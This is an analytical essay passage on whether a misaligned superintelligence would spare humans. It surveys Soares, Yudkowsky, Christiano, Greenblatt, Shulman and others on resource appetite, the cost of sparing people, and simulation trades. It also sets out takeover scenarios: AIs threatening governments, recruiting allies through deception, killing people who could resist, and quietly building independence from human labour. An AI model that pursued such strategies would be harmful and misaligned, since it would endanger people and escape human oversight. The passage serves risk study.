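The agent is indifferent to region h if U_h is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there matters to it. Actions in a region can use up resources or produce them, and the agent can use what it produces elsewhere. Suppose some plan in region h returns everything it uses plus a surplus, and the surplus lets the agent do better in other regions than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from h. The result also holds for an agent that cares about h a little, as long as it cares less about h than about what it would gain elsewhere.

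In the paper's toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except h, and doesn't care what happens in h. If the other regions have enough 0s to flip, it burns all the digits in h, or all but one.

The general theorem is weaker than the toy example. It guarantees only that the agent takes *something* from the region, and people can survive losing something. The agent can also leave a region alone if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is true of Earth, since even humans extract a surplus from it. But they treat all the space that people occupy as one region. If you divide it up, the test applies separately to the Sahara, the North Sea and a valley in the Andes, and the agent might strip some of them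 and leave others. Real places share an atmosphere, though, so a valley that isn't worth stripping can still become unlivable because of what the AI does nearby. The model leaves this out by assuming that the agent can act on each region independently.

### How much would an AI want?

All of this assumes that an AI would seek a great deal of power, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments show it would. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that even if power is useful for a great many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

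This is a good objection to the claim that AIs will be indifferent, but a weaker one to Soares, who is talking about AIs that already are. An indifferent AI has no concern for anyone's welfare, but it might still decline to grab power because it has something like Thorstad's respect for rules. The formal paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises this possibility and suggests that, if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers don't choose preferences at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad complains that several of the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, although we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make.

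Thorstad also criticises a well-known 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, under most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach, the agent does better to keep its options open than to enter a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never get out. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems silly because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then the number of states was also a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in the original theorem. Intuitions about what counts as an option don't establish how much land or energy an AI would use.

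Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly that an AI would have a large appetite for resources. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book, starts from the human desire for oxygen. You will fight for air if your scuba gear fails, but once you have enough, you stop thinking about it. Your wish to make the world better is probably harder to satisfy, and a person with both desires can always use more resources. An AI with a hundred strange goals could likewise always use more if even one of those goals were impossible to satisfy fully.

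Even simple goals can be like this. Suppose an AI wants only to paint a particular car red. It might use extra energy to check that the car is red, and then build defences in case anybody tries to paint it blue.

The arithmetic behind this argument is sound. If an AI adds its goals together, one more unit of resources is worth the sum of what it contributes to each goal. When ninety-nine goals are satisfied and one is not, that sum is above zero, but it may be only slightly above, and taking the unit involves effort, delay and risk. One unsatisfied goal therefore shows that an AI would take everything if doing so had no downsides. When there are downsides, the AI stops once they outweigh the value of the next unit. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that a superintelligence could take almost everything with little effort, delay or risk, but then the argument depends on the AI's power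 as well as its goals.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if developers built a lazy AI, it might create a hard-working servant, as a very lazy person would if given the chance. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because such AIs would make less money. Yudkowsky remarks in the MIRI piece that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another.

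There is some evidence that AIs could have more modest wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. Its main example is an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which developers could simply provide. The paper says this probably won't keep working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, so the proposal is more relevant to the next few systems than to the one Soares has in mind.

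An AI that wanted only limited resources could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even if it wanted only a few solar systems, it would still have to start on Earth, and the straightforward way to start is to use up the Earth.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, uses examples from nature to argue the opposite. He observes that species with conflicting aims usually settle into one of three arrangements, none of them catastrophic. They may cooperate, as humans do with bees, which we could exterminate but depend on for pollination. They may avoid each other, as a diver swims away from a jellyfish instead of trying to kill them all. Or the stronger species may ignore the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. He argues that greater intelligence wouldn't change how likely these outcomes are, because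 technology that makes it easier to kill a competitor also makes it easier to avoid or work with one.

Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be very destructive. Humans have wiped out many species they had no feelings about, and he gives rainforest plants and animals as an example. But he thinks such cases are a small share of the total.

The species humans have harmed are a small share of the total partly because most species were never in our way. Nobody wanted to build on the open ocean, for example, so the survival of plankton is little evidence of what happens when an indifferent species wants the place where you live. A fairer sample would include only species whose land or water humans had a use for, which would exclude most plankton but keep rainforest species. It would also include extinct species.

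*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to estimate what share of species go extinct because a much more capable species appears. It draws on cases such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived and the island birds that died out after people brought in other mammals. The estimates run from zero to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.524%. The arithmetic mean is nearly thirteen times higher because a few very bad cases pull it up. An average can't tell us whether humans would be one of those cases, but we might be, since we are large animals that need a lot of land.

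Counting species also misses partial catastrophes. Brennan-Marquez mentions that people kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes without coming close to a catastrophe for mosquitoes as a class. By the same standard, an AI could kill several billion people and still count as peaceful.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare us to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many people like them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People want land and wood, and they keep taking more land even when they already have plenty. This is a better comparison than plankton because humans and chimpanzees compete for the same land. Taken literally, though, it supports the idea that harm would be uneven. Chimpanzees in some forests have lost everything, while those in others live much as before. Some of the survivors are alive because people care about them, and an indifferent AI wouldn't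 care about us. Others are alive because loggers and farmers haven't reached their forests yet.

None of these animals has had to live beside something that doesn't need a biosphere. Humans need breathable air and moderate temperatures, and our reasons for maintaining them also protect many creatures we never think about. An AI's machines have different needs. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists things a superintelligence might find useful, including covering Earth with infrastructure and scorching it with waste heat, or cooling it almost to absolute zero for efficient computing. If an AI rebuilt its surroundings on this scale, past relations between species would be a poor guide, because they all took place on a planet that suited both sides.

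Brennan-Marquez's point about intelligence also overlooks that better technology, while making it easier to avoid a competitor, makes more places worth taking. Stone Age people, for example, had no use for the oil under the North Sea. He agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares that an AI would compare the disadvantages of taking a place with those of leaving it alone, but disagrees with them about which would be greater. The reasons to avoid a fight matter less as the AI's advantage grows.

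An indifferent AI would cooperate with people only while they had something to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model agent trades when trade yields more than force, and Soares uses horses to illustrate what happens when it no longer does. The horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are kept largely because people enjoy having them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful model, in which a superintelligence behaves like a far-sighted autocrat. It refrains from hurting people, and may even nurture them, because it benefits from what they produce. This would protect only people whose output was worth more than the land and energy they used.

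### A spherical Earth and a game of Go

Brennan-Marquez uses two imaginary AIs to show how much an indifferent AI's effect on people depends on its goal. The first AI's goal is to turn Earth into a perfect sphere for astrophysical experiments, and he grants that it might doom humanity. The second AI's goal is to master the board game Go, and people might never notice it.

An AI that wanted to make Earth a perfect sphere would first have to remove the bulge caused by the planet's spin, which puts the equator about 21 km farther from the centre than the poles. It would have to remove roughly 7 km of rock at the equator and add roughly 14 km at the poles. The digging would take place between 35° north and 35° south, where most people live, and the rock would be piled up everywhere else. Someone in Tokyo, close to the dividing line, would already be at about the right height and might survive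 the early stages. The AI would then level the hills and buildings, and finally turn to the water. Spread evenly over a smooth planet, the oceans would be about 2.6 km deep everywhere, so the harm would be uneven only until the AI finished.

An AI with a lower standard, such as a sphere accurate to within 25 km, would have nothing to do, because Earth already meets it.

Whether the Go player is harmless may depend on what its goal means. Brennan-Marquez describes that goal as mastering the game *exhaustively*. If that means beating every human, computers reached that level years ago and the AI could stop. If it means finding the best move in every legal position, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ positions and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An AI that checked them one by one could use up everything in reach and still have almost all of them left to check. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention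 an older version of this worry, Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume Earth to build supercomputers.

Everyone would be in the way of an AI trying to reshape Earth into a sphere, because its goal covers the whole surface. The Go-playing AI needs only energy and computing, which it can get in whatever order is convenient. People who share its power grid or live on good sites for data centres would be in the way first, and it might reach a remote island last. If its goal had no end point, the innocent-looking Go player would probably cause the more uneven catastrophe, at least for a while.

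### When the harm would be uneven

An AI might stop expanding because it has enough. If its goals needed only the output of one large power station, it would harm the people who depended on that station or lived where it built, but leave most of humanity unaffected. In principle this could last indefinitely, but only if the AI never found a use for more, never built a more ambitious successor, and never expanded to keep people from switching it off. Every other powerful AI would also have to limit itself in the same way, since one that didn't could take what the first had left alone.

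An AI with limited power would have to be selective even if it wanted everything. It could seize resources from people who couldn't defend them, but it might lose more than it gained by attacking a well-armed state. It would also need workers. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI) warns that an AI which killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. Such an AI would have reason to spare chip makers, miners and power engineers, but not a farmer whose land it wanted for solar panels. The workers would lose this protection once robots could do their jobs. If people stopped the AI before then, the survivors would be permanently safe from it. This seems the most plausible way for indifference to cause a catastrophe that stays partial.

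Geography could also make the harm uneven. An AI that built mostly in sunny deserts, beside cold water and near ore deposits would displace the people there and leave others alone. But distance would stop protecting people if the AI's industry grew large enough to heat the whole planet. Suppose the industry runs on fusion or on power beamed from space, so that all the energy it uses adds heat to the Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An industry using 12,000 terawatts would add a tenth to the heat that Earth has to radiate away. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would warm by about 6°C, before any feedback effects. That would be terrible in India but survivable in much of Siberia. If the industry's energy use then doubled twice, the warming would exceed 20°C and hardly anywhere would be safe.

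Power use would grow from 20 terawatts to 12,000 in just over nine doublings, and to 48,000 in just over eleven. If the industry doubled every year, people far from the factories would have about a decade before the heat became a serious problem, and those in the coldest places would have a couple of years more. If it doubled every month, the heat would become a serious problem for everyone within a year. These are rough figures for one side effect. An AI could avoid the warming by moving its industry into space, but an indifferent AI would do that only if it also took fewer resources.

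All of these limits apply early in the AI's growth, when it has few factories, little power to spare and a continuing need for human labour, so most people would be out of its way. But this stage may be short. In AI 2027, the robots expand around people for only about three months. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also expects industrial expansion to kill people by default.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Levin argues that explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people while they passively look on, because they would fight back. Such resistance makes a long, quiet period of uneven harm less likely than one would expect from the heat figures alone. Villagers who lose their water to a data centre may sabotage it, and their government may bomb it. The AI would then have a reason to kill people who had never been on land it wanted, starting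 with those best able to stop it.

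## What it would cost an AI to spare people, and how many it would spare

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt agree that a powerful AI with no concern for people would probably kill them, but they doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent. They argue that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even slight concern might be enough.

### The cost of waiting

Keeping human bodies alive takes very little energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. Earth absorbs about 150,000 times that much power from sunlight.

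The larger loss would come from delay. While an AI held back to keep Earth liveable, or stopped to move people somewhere safe, some galaxies would pass out of its reach. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. A month is about one part in 166 billion of the time since the Big Bang, so a patient AI would lose very little by waiting.

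Greenblatt estimates what share of all the resources the AIs will eventually reach would be needed to spare people. Preserving Earth as a living planet would probably take less than a billionth. Ruining the planet but keeping people alive in shelters would take even less. Keeping people only as emulations, which are software copies made by scanning their brains, would take the least, perhaps about a trillionth. Christiano similarly guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. These are rough guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but even if they are too low by a factor of a thousand, preserving Earth would take only about a millionth.

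Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's combined resources is about $100 a year. A billionth is about $100,000. People spend far more than $100 a year on minor goals, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's goals were even roughly as varied as ours, it would keep people alive even if that were one of its least important goals.

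The AI might be able to build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it gathered people into them, and then resume building. After that, it could give the survivors a whole star to live on and lose almost nothing compared with what it lost by pausing.

None of this gives an AI a reason to spare people, as Yudkowsky illustrates with his example of a billionaire. Christiano and Greenblatt don't claim that it does, but they disagree with him about whether an AI would care about people at all.

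### Where slight concern might come from

Training might give an AI some concern for people. Christiano argues that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and that we spend more than a millionth of our resources on protecting the interests of weaker creatures, although evolution was not aimed at making us do so. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely as evolution to produce some real concern. The messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them favours people.

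One example is weak evidence, and our treatment of animals isn't very reassuring. People give money to animal charities, but they also kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food. Christiano answers that we kill cows because it helps us get something else we want, and that we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. If he is right, slight concern protects the weak only when harming them brings almost no benefit, so his case depends on whether the estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people are roughly correct.

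The other proposed source is trade with someone else who values humans. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping us alive. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, our descendants should run many realistic simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over. They should give ten real planets to each simulated AI that commits to leaving people alone. An AI that took over our world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might leave Earth alone in the hope of getting the planets.

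An AI whose only goal is to acquire planets would lose one planet by sparing Earth in the real world and gain ten by sparing it in a simulation. It should therefore spare Earth if it estimates the chance that it is in such a simulation at more than one in eleven. Matolcsi wants the AI to commit early, before it is clever enough to find out which world it is in.

Soares objects to versions of the argument that rely on other branches of quantum reality, in which humans kept control of AI and have the resources to trade for our survival. He thinks our success or failure may already be nearly settled, which would make these branches extremely rare. If success required 75 coin flips to land the right way, the survivors couldn't get us a single star even if they offered everything they had. He also expects them to have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly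 that bad, and he thinks the relevant starting point could be 200 years ago, when much less was settled. He also promises to contribute from his own share if he gets the chance. He admits that the deal is bad for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, since it gives up several planets in one world to save one in another.

An AI might also spare people to protect its reputation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that had destroyed its creators, and that the AI could guard against this by keeping people alive, which would take few resources. But if sparing people requires so little, it is weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy. Distant aliens would also find it hard to check how humans were doing, so the AI might find it easier to kill everyone and fake the evidence.

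Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He sees about a 20% chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have it and that it would suffice. A reader who replied to his notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, giving 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. Nobody has evidence that could settle this disagreement, because it concerns the values of systems that don't exist and the behavior of aliens we haven't encountered.

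### Concern of the wrong kind

That reader also argues that slight concern would be almost as hard to instil as full alignment, because a great many things have to go right for an AI to care about people themselves and keep caring once it is superintelligent. Developers who can manage all that can probably prevent the takeover too. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They say that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight, and that only the second would reliably leave us a small share of the future.

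Greenblatt answers that developers wouldn't need to instil this concern on purpose, because ordinary commercial training could produce it. Slight concern also requires less than full alignment, since the AI has to give up only a billionth of what it wants, rather than put human interests ahead of its other aims whenever they conflict. But if most of the difficulty is in getting an AI to care about actual people instead of something similar, slight concern isn't much easier to produce than strong concern.

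Yudkowsky and Soares give many examples of how an AI might care about the wrong thing. It might grant every human wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes permanent dictator.

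An AI might also preserve people in an altered form. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that even humans who love nature might want to change the parasites whose larvae eat their hosts alive, at least by giving the victims an anaesthetic. An AI might likewise want to change some part of human nature. Greenblatt's reader expects something cruder, such as low-quality simulated humans who spend all day telling the AI that its work is amazing.

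Christiano thinks these examples overlook an ordinary part of kindness. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else. An AI with even a little of this attitude wouldn't rewrite people who begged it not to. This is a good reply to the nematode paradise and the forced simulation, since asking people first would rule both out. It is weaker when people agree to each small change and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano during their exchange, coming to think it more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them.

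### Impatience, rivals and never getting round to it

An AI could have the right kind of concern and still let everyone die. Greenblatt gives three ways this might happen. The first is that the AI might be impatient, so that it would lose far more than a billionth of what it wants by waiting a month. It wouldn't have to be very impatient by human standards. If it valued next year's results 5% less than this year's, a month's delay would reduce their value by about 0.4%, which is roughly four million times a billionth. But Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also have more reason to accept a deal from humans and less reason to take over, since much of what it stood to gain would lose its value before it won.

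Several AIs might also be racing each other. If two AIs both waited a month, they would end up with nearly as much as if neither had, but if only one waited and their factories doubled every month, it would be half its rival's size by the end of the pause. Christiano thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs smart enough to take over might be able to agree to a pause, but if that took a long time, the ones that cared least about people would have grown the most by then.

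The last possibility is that the AI wants to spare people but never gets round to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. You might want to thank a teacher you had thirty years ago, and a stamp costs almost nothing, but you may well never send the letter. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this than we are. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand that it wanted people to live and still do nothing about it.

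An AI that cared more about people would overcome many of these obstacles. Greenblatt estimates that there is perhaps a 30% chance that an AI gives human survival more than a thousandth of the weight in its decisions.

### Eight million stars

The reader who doubted Greenblatt's odds also gave a numerical example of what slight concern might look like. The AI assigns −1 to killing a living human, 1,000 to a star it can use for its own purposes, and 10 to a star it gives to humans. It would never simply give humans a star, because it would lose 990 points each time. But killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it could gain from 8 million stars, so it would give up our solar system if that would save everyone.

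Another reader objected to this kind of reasoning because a tiny share of the AI's resources can still be a large amount. If the AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources is a whole galaxy. A galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth 100 trillion points to this AI, or 12,500 times as much as all eight billion lives, so it would let everyone die rather than give up the galaxy. It cares about people exactly as much as before, and the share of its resources it would have to give up could be the same in both cases.

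| What the AI can reach | Stars lost if sparing Earth costs a billionth | What those stars are worth to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 100 | 100,000 | Spares people |
| 80,000 galaxies | 8 million | 8 billion | Could go either way |
| A billion galaxies | 100 billion | 100 trillion | Lets people die |

If the AI could reach a billion galaxies, it wouldn't even spare people as emulations. That would take a trillionth of its stars, or 100 million, and it would give up only 8 million to save everyone. If pausing for a month means losing a galaxy, giving up 8 million stars would allow a pause of about three and a half minutes.

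Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of your resources on something even after you learn how rich you are. Suppose one woman gives a thousandth of her income to a donkey sanctuary, and another owns the sanctuary's field but would sell it to anyone who offered more than $8,000. Today you might say that both care slightly about donkeys. If the first woman gets rich, her donations grow and the donkeys do very well, but the second woman would let the donkeys lose their field once a developer offered more than $8,000.

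To predict whether people survive, we need to know how an AI weighs its concern for them against its other aims, and calling that concern "slight" doesn't specify this. An AI that always sets aside a small share of its resources for people will spare Earth however many galaxies it can reach. An AI that places a fixed value on each life, and values every extra star as much as the last, will spare people only if doing so means giving up few enough stars. If each new galaxy mattered less to it than the one before, even a fixed value on each life might be enough, because the last galaxy would add very little. An AI with a strict rule against killing wouldn't weigh lives against stars at all.

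Greenblatt thinks that setting aside a share of resources for people is a fairly natural way to care about them. Even people with rather utilitarian views, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics think humans are unusual in this, and that a trained AI is more likely to give up only a fixed amount of resources to spare people. Nobody can yet look inside a model and tell which form its concern would take at that scale. Its concern may not have either form yet, since no model has had to choose between people and a galaxy.

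### Everyone or a sample

Suppose an AI values each life separately and is willing to give up some resources to save it. If it spares people by leaving Earth habitable, it will usually save either everyone or no one, because keeping the air breathable for eight billion people takes no more resources than keeping it breathable for one.

With shelters, the AI has to gather people, and some are much harder to gather than others. It should keep going as long as

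(value of a life) × (people brought in per day) > (cost of a day's delay)

Suppose the AI loses a galaxy for each month of delay, or about 3.3 billion stars a day, and values each life at 100 stars. It would stop collecting people once it was reaching fewer than about 33 million a day. If the last 200 million people were so scattered that it could collect only 20 million of them a day, it would leave them behind. The fishing village in the South Pacific would be among the last places the AI reached, so it might leave the villagers behind too.

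Shelter space might also run short if people needed it early in the growth of AI industry. If each person used 10 kilowatts, about four times today's average, everyone together would need about 80 terawatts. That is less than 1% of the power used by the 12,000-terawatt industry that would overheat the planet. But it is half the power AI industry would use at 160 terawatts, three doublings above humanity's present use. If crops failed or the water became toxic that early, an AI that cared slightly about people might house some and let the rest die.

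An AI would spare far fewer people if it were satisfied with a sample, for example because it wanted humans to exist but didn't mind which ones or how many. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* suggests that an AI that thought humans might be useful later could have reason to keep a small but genetically viable population as an example of the species, but doubts that this would justify supporting nearly eight billion people. A colony of 10,000 would be about one person in 820,000. Even an AI that wanted variety, and kept 500 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, would save only 3.5 million people and let more than 99.9% of humanity die, which is effectively omnicide rather than a partial catastrophe.

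The sample might not be alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants a record of its own history and preserves our brains in amber, or keeps a file of how our atoms were arranged. They think the most plausible way for humans to go on living after AI is that aliens one day buy a copy of this record and run the people in it as software in a kind of zoo, though they don't consider this a happy ending.

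The number of people a trade would save depends on what the AI is rewarded for. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets, minus a share proportional to the number of people it killed, so an AI that killed half of humanity would get five. But he would still give it two planets as long as it permanently left some human population alive and free. If two planets is the minimum reward, an AI that had already killed four-fifths of humanity would lose nothing more by killing everyone except a small colony. He would also give two planets if the AI killed people's bodies but ran their minds as emulations, provided their experiences were like ours. An AI that had reached the minimum would therefore have some reason to choose emulations, which probably take fewer resources. For the trade to protect everyone, the reward would have to keep falling with every death.

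An AI might instead object only to killing people itself, and its behavior would then depend on what it counted as killing. If it counted deaths caused by its waste heat and pollution, it would have to keep Earth habitable or move everyone into shelters. It would then save more people than an AI that placed a modest value on each life. If it counted only deliberate attacks, it could buy up farmland, stop growing food on it, and let people go hungry. People with their own land and clean water might survive while those in cities starved. That could be a partial catastrophe, at least until the AI wanted the remaining farms or its industry heated the whole planet.

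An AI that refused to kill anyone might still let humanity die out slowly. It could keep everyone comfortable but allow no children, or make life as software so attractive that hardly anyone stayed biological. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that superintelligence arrives smoothly and that the AIs may well be somewhat nice. It still guesses that most biological humans would die 10 to 80 years later, unless they gradually died out or became emulations without clearly agreeing to it. Under Greenblatt's 300-year rule, a slow end like this could count as extinction, unless people who could have carried on made an informed choice to stop.

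## Killing some people to take or keep power

An AI willing to spare people after it had won might still kill many of them to win. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that very slight concern for humans probably wouldn't reduce these deaths much, even if it was enough to stop an AI's factories from killing everyone. The AI would have more to lose by sparing people during a takeover. Pausing its industry for a month might mean giving up a billionth of what it wants. If killing people raised its chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about a hundredth, which is ten million times as much.

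Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points, so if anyone survives, the average toll is about 21%, or 1.7 billion people. But he thinks a takeover could also kill a majority of humanity or almost no one.

### Who would die

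An AI that kills to take or keep power has a reason to be selective even if it doesn't care who lives, because only some people can affect whether it succeeds.

Threats are the clearest example. Carl Shulman, who has long studied AI risk, discussed them on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. If an AI could kill most of a country's citizens, a government that had planned to destroy its servers would have to treat it more like a nuclear power than a criminal. The AI might have to carry out its threat on somebody before anyone believed it. But it would also have to spare whoever gave in, because people who expect to die either way have no reason to surrender. Shulman imagines an AI that protects those who yield while everyone else visibly dies. The victims would be people who refused to yield, or whose governments refused.

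The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a government should accept losing most of its population rather than permanently hand power to an AI. Shulman answered that its leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true. Shulman is probably right about most governments, but they wouldn't all have to make the same choice. If some surrendered and others fought, the death toll would vary from country to country.

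An AI might also kill people because of what they could do to it. A general or a data centre manager is more dangerous to it than a toddler, so an AI that could identify the dangerous people might need to kill relatively few. Soares argues in his post that killing people would be easier than watching them all, and asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists in place. Paul Christiano comments that a weak AI might be unable to make sure humans weren't a threat without killing them. He thinks a very powerful AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader answers Soares that even several AI guards for every human would use very little of what such an AI had.

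If Christiano is right, weaker AIs would kill more people, and Greenblatt expects this too. In the least violent takeover Shulman describes, the AI waits while countries that distrust each other build automated armies, which one day stop taking orders. Hardly anyone needs to die, because no human force is left that could resist. But an AI might not be able to wait that long, because people might discover its plans or a newer model with different aims might replace it. If it acted early, it would have to fight people who could still resist.

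Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and these catastrophes would stay partial because the survivors would have won. Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. As a made-up example, if each of ten independent AIs had a 5% chance of benefiting, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would. He adds that some safety measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

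### When AIs fight each other

Christiano thinks conflict is a more likely cause of human deaths than pure indifference, because a few days' head start matters far more to an AI with a rival of equal strength than to one without such a rival. An AI at war might seize power stations and farmland that it would otherwise leave alone. The people most at risk would be those living on land useful for the war, or near something the other side wanted to destroy.

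He thinks it possible that an AI would kill people for resources simply because it didn't care about them. But he considers this less likely than deaths from a war between AIs, a takeover by a weak AI, or an AI with an unusual preference, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Shulman gives a different reason to doubt that AIs would fight. A lion that attacks one of its many neighbours risks being killed, and even if it wins, it has removed only one competitor. AIs that fought each other would likewise fall behind any that stayed out of the war. But Shulman warns that mutual destruction may deter AIs less than it deters people. Developers create and delete copies of an AI all the time, so it might not mind losing most of its copies if a few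 survived with the means to rebuild.

### Human allies

An AI that wants human allies has a reason to kill fewer people. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, expects AIs to recruit allies through deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies could own property on the AIs' behalf, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. An AI might also make a deal with a government to protect its territory.

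Shulman describes how such deals could divide humanity. If the United States and its allies led in AI, a rogue AI could approach countries that were behind, or that had poor relations with the rest of the world, and offer them advanced technology in exchange for a place to build robots and servers. It could prove its value by delivering some of the technology immediately. It could also point out that if one country refused, another might accept.

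Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that a country that turned the AI down might still face a leading power racing ahead, or a rival that had taken the deal. He also thinks an AI could threaten leaders personally, and that a president might then agree to something terrible for the country.

The AI might not need many allies. Shulman says that in the Iraq wars, better sensors and aiming helped American forces inflict perhaps a hundred casualties for each one they suffered. If an AI could improve an ally's weapons that much, one country might soon be too dangerous for the others to attack. This would protect that country's population and leave everyone else worse off. Karnofsky mentions recruiting individuals as well as governments. An AI whose only allies were a few thousand individuals would have much less reason to protect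 the people around them.

Human groups could use obedient AI to seize power in much the same way, but that would be misuse.

### Dependence on human labour

An AI might also have to spare people who don't support it. AI Impacts warns that killing everyone too early could doom the AI itself. If everyone suddenly died, power stations would stop working as parts broke and nobody replaced them. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Engineers learn much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship and experience, and it isn't in any textbook. An AI couldn't be sure it could do all this work itself until it had tried.

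The AI could first practise making chips or running a power grid, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice this more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help, though it would need the cooperation of a great many people around the world. One reader objects that AI Impacts overstates these difficulties because it doesn't seriously try to solve them from the AI's point of view.

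Another weakness in the point about practice is that companies already want to automate chip-making and power generation, and will pay for the necessary training and testing. An AI learning to live without humans could therefore do much of its practice openly, as ordinary business.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls the end point of this process "self-sufficient AI". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a population of AIs, with the robots and industry that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), she debates the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose median estimate is 50 years and who sees less than a 10% chance of it happening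 within 20.

Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Fifty million people would be about 0.6% of humanity. Even if each of those workers needed nine other people to feed, house and care for them, the total would be about 6%. The AIs' need for human labour is therefore a strong argument that they would not kill everyone, but only a weak argument that they would not kill a very large number of people.

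An AI would find it hard to kill only the people it didn't need, though. Lee points out that the necessary jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something important, somebody has to work there. These workers have families and neighbours, and if an AI killed those people, the workers might stop working or sabotage the equipment. A disaster that spread freely would kill workers too. While its supply chain is this large, an AI would probably have to leave whole regions alone to keep the workers it needed.

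### What robots can do in 2026

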